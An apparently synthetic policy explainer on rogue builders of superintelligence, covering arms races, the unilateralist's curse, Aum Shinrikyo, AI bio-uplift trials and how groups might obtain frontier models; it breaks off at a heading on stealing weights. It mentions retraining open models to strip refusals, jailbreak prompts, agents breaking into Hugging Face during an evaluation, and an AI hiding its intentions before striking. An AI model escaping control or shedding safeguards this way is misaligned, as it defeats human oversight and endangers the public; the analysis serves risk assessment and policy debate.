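# Rogue Actors and Superintelligent AI: Is Building Rival AI the Answer?

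## Rogue builders, guardrails and opposing AI: the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Much of the worry about these companies concerns what they might do by accident. But even if they behaved well, another person, group or state might build or steal such a system and run it without the usual safety measures. One proposed remedy is opposing AI, meaning systems that detect, block or defeat a hostile AI. Critics reply that building it amounts to an arms race, which could itself cause the catastrophe that opposing AI is meant to prevent.

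A rogue actor, in the broad sense, is anyone who builds or uses powerful AI outside the safety rules that others accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security, applies the term more narrowly to terrorist groups and small pariah states. The narrow sense leaves out rich companies and large states that skip precautions, although a respectable owner would not make a carelessly built superintelligence any safer.

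### Models, compute and alignment

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Compute is the chips and computing work needed to train a model and then run it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation above 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They also point out that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that a government can track. Weights are just files, which a company can either keep on its own servers while letting customers send requests, or publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain.

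Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend, so it matters a good deal which people. An AI that faithfully carries out a mass murderer's orders would be aligned with its operator but badly misaligned with everyone else. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes misalignment as a mismatch between what humans truly intend and how the AI understands and acts on it. He also considers any autonomous, goal-driven superintelligence potentially catastrophic unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

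An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it would form a research force no human institution could match, and even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But automating the research does not guarantee an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. For an explosion, the loop has to speed up even when the stock of chips stays fixed, and the second step may fail because researchers need chips to test ideas.

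Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough estimate of how much limited compute slows AI research. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour × compute. With compute unchanged, finding improvements two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. If AI's contribution to AI research does lead to runaway progress, a lead of a few months could become large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Much of the argument about who should build first depends on that possibility.

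### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models, which are stronger than the public ones, are counted. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests of public models. The gains are uneven.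 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on tasks such as coding remains exponential, but that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems to be better researchers than any human team in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is no evidence that the gains will carry over to every other field. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI records in its own work, and 41 times Google's. Superintelligence within a few years is a serious possibility, but its date is disputed.

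### Two dangers

A malicious actor wants mass harm or illegitimate power. The danger there is a superintelligence that obeys. A reckless actor wants no catastrophe but skips the precautions that would prevent one, and the danger is a superintelligence that obeys nobody. The technical name for the second outcome is loss of control: the AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. (The blogger Scott Alexander's names for the two builders are Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral.)

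Bengio thinks the malicious route is the fastest. Once the method for building a destructive superintelligence is public, one person with the skills and hardware could use it. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Bengio illustrates the reckless route with an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to cut the human population, because its orders didn't make clear what counted as harm. Competition makes such accidents more likely, since an army or a company may find that its AI performs better with more autonomy. A small, early example came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

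People often conflate the misuse of AI with the loss of control over it. The headline of Lee (2026), *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, is about loss of control, but the article's summary is mostly about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people far more than AI itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) takes nearly the reverse position. It predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, whatever the builder's motives.

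Real cases can combine malicious use with loss of control. An AI agent called ChaosGPT was once set up with instructions to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it to imagine a stronger system whose malicious owner tells it to "survive and spread" and then cannot call it back. Similarly, if aligning a superintelligence is hard, one built by a terrorist group with no skill in alignment will probably not obey the group. An AI that carries out such a group's orders is therefore the main worry only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if the group steals a system that someone else has already aligned.

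The distinction matters because measures against one danger can miss the other, or feed it:

- **Better alignment methods** help a reckless builder who is willing to use them. They also give a malicious builder a more dependable weapon.
- **Inspection, liability and persuasion** can work on a company whose staff and shareholders would rather stay alive. They have little purchase on someone who wants mass death.
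- **Keeping advanced chips from outsiders** may stop a cult. It does nothing about a careless company that already owns the chips.
- **Opposing AI** might defeat a malicious group's system, but it adds another superintelligence to the world, and its builders could lose control of that one too.

The third point is a current concern. Franzen recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives." *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. That came shortly after the company announced it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. A former employee's accusation and a campaigner's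 account do not prove recklessness, but they do show that a reckless actor need not be an outsider.

### Why guardrails come off

Guardrails are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep an AI from causing serious harm. A model gets most of its abilities from its main training, which takes enormous compute. The developer then trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests. When customers use the model, the developer's servers screen its inputs and outputs, and staff can close the accounts of people who misuse it.

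These guardrails work only while the developer controls the model. If someone else obtains the weights, by stealing them or because the developer published them, the screening and account checks on the developer's servers no longer apply. The model will still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the new owner can retrain it, which takes far less work than creating the underlying ability. Guardrails don't remove that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading systems without safeguards against bioweapons already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks.

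A model's restrictions can fail even when it stays on its developer's servers. Bengio recalls that within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found prompts that got around its rules. He also expected open models to let any hacker add their own instructions. Open models are now strong. In October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the developer Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored close to the best closed models.

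A breakthrough in alignment would not solve the problem of rogue builders because, as Bengio notes, knowing how to build a safe superintelligence is not the same as knowing how to stop others from building an unsafe one. It would still help, because fewer builders would cause a disaster by accident. Guardrails depend on whoever holds the model, so a malicious act may be possible only after someone else has been careless. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* takes this approach, examining mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack.

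### Two kinds of race

An arms race ordinarily means a contest between states for superior armed forces, with no fixed end point, in which each side builds because the other does. Britain and Germany had a battleship race before 1914. In AI, the term covers any contest in which rivals speed up their work on more capable systems because they fear falling behind. People apply it to two quite different situations.

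In a race against a rogue group, the defenders have far more money, chips and staff. They need working defences before the group gets its system, and they often will not know who the group is. Slowing down will not persuade the group to do the same. But the defenders' pace still affects the group, because a small group gets much of its capability from other developers' published research, released weights or stolen files. Faster progress by the defenders can therefore speed up the group too.

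States in a race can at least partly see what their rivals are doing and respond to it, so restraint or escalation by one can prompt the same from the other. International-relations scholars call the harmful case a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The race against rogue actors uses the same machines as the race between states, which is a problem for supporters of opposing AI. An American project to build a superintelligence against terrorists would look to Beijing much like a bid to dominate China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would move to stop an openly declared American project of this kind before it succeeded.

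### What "stabilising" means

Writers on all sides call their proposals stabilising. The word can mean that a policy reduces the incentive to strike first, to build faster, or to skimp on safety. A policy that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

The incentive to strike first is the classic nuclear concern. A good missile shield can encourage either side to attack, because its owner would have little fear of retaliation and the other side might want to act before the shield was ready. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972. A rival's approaching breakthrough can create the same temptation. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

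The incentive to build faster depends on how much the winner gains and how much the runner-up loses. If the first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, both are enormous, and a government may rush even when it would prefer that nobody rushed.

Cutting back on safety is a separate choice, though haste encourages it. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, which would be over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

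The three incentives can conflict. A developer with a long lead has time for months of extra testing, which improves safety, but its lead frightens rivals and gives them more reason to attack. A credible threat of sabotage makes rushing less attractive, but it also keeps everyone ready to strike.

### Four answers

Four answers to the rogue builder have serious defenders.

1. **Many competing AIs:** spread capable AI widely, so that the many systems in ordinary hands can contain the few in bad ones.
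2. **A responsible lead:** keep the most careful builders ahead, so that their stronger systems can protect everyone from whatever a rogue actor builds later.
3. **Deterrence by sabotage:** let states threaten to disable each other's bids for superintelligence, an arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.
4. **Denial of access:** keep chips, weights and dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors and, in the strictest version, ban superintelligence for everybody.

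Some of these approaches can be combined. Hendrycks and colleagues want great powers to deter each other with threats of sabotage, and want states to deny terrorists the means to do harm. They argue that deterrence restrains what an actor intends to do, and that rogue actors are too unpredictable to deter, so states must limit what those actors can do.

The answers differ on two questions. The first is whether defence can beat attack when both sides have very capable AI. Widespread AI protects people only if it can, and a responsible lead protects them only if a stronger defender can at least stop a weaker attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defence can win where engineered diseases and critical infrastructure are concerned, and if they are right, the case for denial is much stronger. The second question is whether racing makes catastrophe more likely. Those who want responsible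 builders to stay ahead have to believe that racing is safer than letting someone worse win. Supporters of deterrence or a ban hold that the race is a large part of the danger, whoever leads.

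## Who would build such a system, and how many people it would take

All four answers assume that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence without precautions. How likely that is depends on how many people could do it and how many of them would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the same problem for technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Easy nukes

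An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Banning metal would have been hopeless. Eventually, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments then keep order through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

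The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them severely.

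Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is pushing the world towards easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Even a weapon that is hard to make can threaten civilisation if one use does enough damage. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years. A superintelligence able to overpower everyone would be like the disease, because only one team would have to succeed.

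### The arithmetic

Suppose that N actors are able to build a catastrophic system, and that each has the same small probability p of trying in a given year. The chance that one of them refrains is 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Able actors (N) | At least one attempt in a year | At least one in ten years |
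|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) makes a similar calculation for accidents. If 500 people in a world of ten billion each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance of doom would be 99% per decade.

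The figure of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, and uncertainty about it greatly affects the chance of an attempt. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 50,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with a million able actors the yearly chance of an attempt falls from near certainty to about 50%. Differences between individuals matter much less, since the result depends almost entirely on the sum of their probabilities. But people with the ability are not a random sample of humanity. Years of training may put off unstable people, while somebody bent on destruction has a special reason to acquire the skill.

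The decisions are not independent either. Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea. If attacks come in clusters, more years pass with none, and the bad years are worse. Governments would also respond to the first attack and might reduce N before the second, but that helps only if the first is survivable.

Finally, attempts can fail. If one in a hundred succeeds, a million able actors would create a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, rather than near certainty. Over ten years, the chance would still be 63%.

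### When the most optimistic builder decides

The same formula applies to people who mean well, and for them p can be far higher. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, and each will act only if the step seems beneficial. Each agent's estimate of the step's value is the true value, V\*, plus a random error. If V\* is negative, nobody should act, but an agent whose error is large and positive will act anyway. The highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the more agents there are, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the true value.

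In one example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, V\*, is −1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. By comparison, if each potential mass murderer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting in a given year, it would take roughly 69,000 of them to reach 50% in a year. The 16% depends on the assumed errors, but the example shows why a few mistaken builders could be as dangerous as a great many people who each have a tiny chance of malice.

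This fits the reckless AI builder well. Suppose ten companies could each train a system that might escape control, and nine judge it too dangerous. The tenth goes ahead, and its staff may have made the most favourable estimate of their own safety methods without being greedy or stupid. Real companies also stand to make a great deal of money, which the model leaves out and which presumably raises their estimates. But AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are partly shared rather than independent.

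The model also assumes that the value of the step is the same whoever takes it. AI builders often deny this, arguing that somebody will build the system and that it had better be them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in a similar way. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell no one. When war came, he told colleagues, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, believing that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

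Bostrom's 2019 paper adds a harder case, in which each side sees the danger and could still run the risk. Manhattan Project scientists calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test produced 15 megatons when scientists had expected six. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had put the risk of ignition at 1% and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

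The curse is avoidable. An agent who knows about it can ask what the step is likely worth given that everyone else who could take it has declined, and demand a higher estimate before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses this point, contrary to the common impression that the curse afflicts every kind of agent. Agents can also agree to abide by a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines.

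*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But a society that can recover from an ill-judged leak might not recover from an uncontrolled superintelligence, so the general record of mavericks only weakly supports letting each AI builder decide alone.

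### Who would want a catastrophe

Most violent people would not cause human extinction even if they could. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that anyone who set out to do so would have to want their own death as well as everyone else's. That excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, because their goals depend on people surviving. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have achieved its aims in Northern Ireland if everyone there were dead.

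Torres finds five kinds of agent that might nevertheless destroy humanity or permanently cripple civilisation. One is superintelligence itself, which could kill people simply because they were in the way of its goals. The others are human:

- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances. The Columbine school killers are an example, and Torres suspects that this is the largest group.
- Ecoterrorists may want to save the biosphere from humans. Some want only the end of industrial society, as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, did.
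- Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe that the world must end in order to be saved.
- Rogue states are unlikely to seek extinction, but one of them might impose a permanent tyranny.

Torres's shorter article adds negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that painlessly destroying humanity would seem to achieve that, but few people, if any, have tried to act on the argument. Some groups have sought mass killing and others mass suicide, but Torres knew of no major sect that wanted to kill everyone *including* its own members. Torres's later revision, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), instead sorts such agents by aim: killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction.

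Suicidal intent is too strict a requirement for superintelligence. A dictator or a militia might want an obedient superintelligence in order to rule, and expect to enjoy the result, but if alignment failed, it could still cause extinction. Torres similarly argues that a state might use nuclear weapons to win a war and unintentionally cause a nuclear winter.

Some people would not consider it a catastrophe if AI replaced humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Neither called for violence, and such opinions are not evidence of a plan. Still, some people who hold them know how to build AI, and a builder who welcomed succession would have less reason to guard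 against loss of control.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The main historical case of a well-funded group that sought mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first promised to avert the apocalypse, then said only members would survive it, and finally decided to bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the turning point was apparently the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

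The cult Aum Shinrikyo did not lack money or staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mostly in Russia. Its "ministry" of science reportedly had over 300 members. The cult's leaders included a physicist, an organic chemist and a spokesman with a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

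Aum looked into plasma guns, earthquake machines and uranium mining in Australia. Its biological programme was more serious but failed completely. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and one member who nearly drowned in a tank of it showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult spread what it hoped was anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but they did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

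Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage. The head of the programme had studied virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and the leaders kept losing interest. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed imprisoned members, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

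The cult's chemists did kill people. In June 1994, Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight. On March 20, 1995, five members released it on Tokyo subway trains during morning rush hour. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, that attack killed 13 people and sickened more than 6,000, and a 14th victim died in 2020. Aum killed 27 people in all.

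Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the program's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many had alleged. Bleek is less reassured, because much of the trouble came from bungling that another group might avoid.

The case also shows that a group can make its members willing to kill, which a fixed probability p per person does not account for. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while many of the others probably helped without knowing it. Most of that dozen had not joined in order to kill. The cult began by hiding an accidental death, then murdered a member who wanted to leave, then a lawyer and the lawyer's family, and each crime made it harder to back out.

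### The record of bioterrorism

Aum was unusual because it had both the wish to cause mass death and the resources to pursue it. Most people who want mass death are isolated, disturbed or impatient, while most people with the relevant skills have careers and families. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed nobody. The list leaves out plotters whom police caught before they released anything.

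That is good evidence that bioterrorists are usually incompetent. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because the median death toll would still be zero even if one attack in fifty killed a million people. It is also barely relevant to reckless builders, who would need to be competent but wouldn't have to want to destroy anything.

Alexander also expects a warning. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and clamp down. He concedes that nobody may try an attack during that interval, because attacks are so rare and AI progress is so fast. If serious attempts came once a decade on average and the interval lasted two years, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent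 as well as deadlier, and that AI-enabled hacking will alarm governments anyway. But he doesn't expect a similar warning from a hostile superintelligence, which would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

### Whether AI supplies the missing competence

AI helps amateurs a great deal with computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

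In laboratory work, however, an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

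The AI group did get further at almost every intermediate step. In a pooled estimate, its success on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, well before the systems of December 2026. In more recent testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, models gave stronger answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

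Intelligence agencies are nevertheless worried. Khanna (2026) reports in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in October 2026 that terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to attack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that a month earlier Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. If any of them meant harm, AI was adding to skills they already had, which may be a more immediate danger than a novice using a chatbot.

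Biology is an imperfect guide to building a superintelligence. Aum's biologists and most of the trial's novices failed at work with living material, which takes hands-on practice. AI development is mostly software work, where current models are strongest. A malicious group without AI researchers could therefore get much of the expertise it lacked from AI itself, provided it had enough chips or a stolen model to start from.

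## Whether a rogue group could obtain superintelligence

Once a superintelligence exists or looks within reach, a group without one could try to obtain one in five ways: train a system from scratch, retrain a published model, steal the weights of a finished model, copy a system's abilities from its outputs, or have a weaker AI do the missing research. Each route has a different main obstacle, and a group can overcome only some of these obstacles with money.

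### Training from scratch

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates it for many models and rates their overall ability on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table below, a closed model is one whose developer has not released its weights.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
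|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Epoch considers the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and gives none for stronger closed models such as GPT-5.5.

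For a rough cost estimate, suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 5 × 10^24 operations, about what the two open models took, would then need 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $7 million. A thousand chips would finish it in five months. Grok 4 would have taken a hundred times as much computation, so it would have cost $700 million and needed 100,000 chips for the same five months. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw 150 megawatts. Besides the final run, developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff, and the leading companies employ thousands of people.

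Aum Shinrikyo, with its $1 billion, could have afforded the smaller run many times over or the larger one about once, and would have ended up with a model from 2025. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, but the first one will presumably take far more than Grok 4 did. A group training at that scale would also have trouble staying hidden, because it would need others to sell or rent it chips and supply power. For now, only states and large companies could train a superintelligence from scratch.

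That could change, because later developers spend much less than early ones to reach the same capability. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same, using roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually wasteful, or Epoch's guess at its compute may be too high, but even compared with GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 used only about one-eleventh of the compute. Index scores are also imprecise, and the compute figures cover only the final training run, so they don't count what the later developer learned from the earlier one's work. Still, if only a government can afford to build superintelligence at first, that may not be true for long.

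### Retraining a published model

A group that downloads an open-weight model avoids nearly all of this expense. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on such models, found wide differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish a model. In its summary of the report, the Centre for Future Generations stresses that nobody can contain a model after its release.

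No open model is superintelligent, and retraining a model to remove its refusals is much easier than retraining it to be more capable. Obtaining superintelligence by retraining an open model therefore depends on the lag between a capability appearing in the best AI systems and reaching open models.

Epoch measures the lag as the time since a closed model first did as well as the best current open model. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, with an index score of 152. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so Epoch averages over many such comparisons. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

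The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The best open model for cyber was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

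As Semafor's headline suggests, the institute thought the gap in cyber was closing. Epoch's estimate of the overall gap, however, rose by one month from three months in October 2025. The two figures cover different periods and abilities, and a one-month change is too small to show a trend.

All of these estimates probably understate the real lag. If a test's questions are public, a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score can then overstate how well it does ordinary work. If open developers do this more than closed ones, their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

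A bigger problem is that outsiders can only test models that companies have released. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that. The measured lag is four months, but the real lag is seven. The difference matters more now that companies use their strongest models to help develop the next ones, because a company gets that benefit before anyone outside has seen the model. Open developers have unreleased models too, but a rogue group cannot download those.

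A small group may also lack the hardware to run a frontier model. But in August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. It has listed no newer estimate. If the finding still holds, anyone with a good gaming computer can run at home a model about as capable as last year's best. Cloud companies could not monitor that use, and controls on advanced chips would not prevent it.

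None of this guarantees that an open superintelligence would follow the first closed one within four months, or even a year. The lag is short because companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai choose to publish their models. If they or their government decided that a superintelligence was too dangerous to publish, the lag could become very long. But this would require every company able to publish one to hold back, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

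### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, before publishing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI acted as a malicious owner might, retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into practice systems.

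Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. o3 was itself below "High", the level of danger at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was already available in biology, but it was not a substantial advance. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

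The design was sensible because OpenAI knew the model better than any outsider and had more compute than a typical criminal, so it was likely to get more out of gpt-oss than most attackers could have at the time. But the result is now mainly of historical interest. o3 scores 147 in Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6 passed that in April 2026 without any hostile retraining. The index measures general ability rather than skill in biology or hacking, so this does not prove that Kimi K2.6 is more dangerous than o3, but it is no longer safe to assume that open models are weaker than o3. The change is clearer in hacking, where GLM-5.3 performs at the level that closed models had reached in the spring of 2026. Epoch has used it to turn published security fixes into working attacks.

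Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. Since nobody can recall a published model, its developer also has to worry about retraining methods not yet invented.

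Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, thinks that making open models safer may be the most important use of safeguards research. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he predicted that 2026 would be a very big year for these models and their risks.

### Stealing the weights

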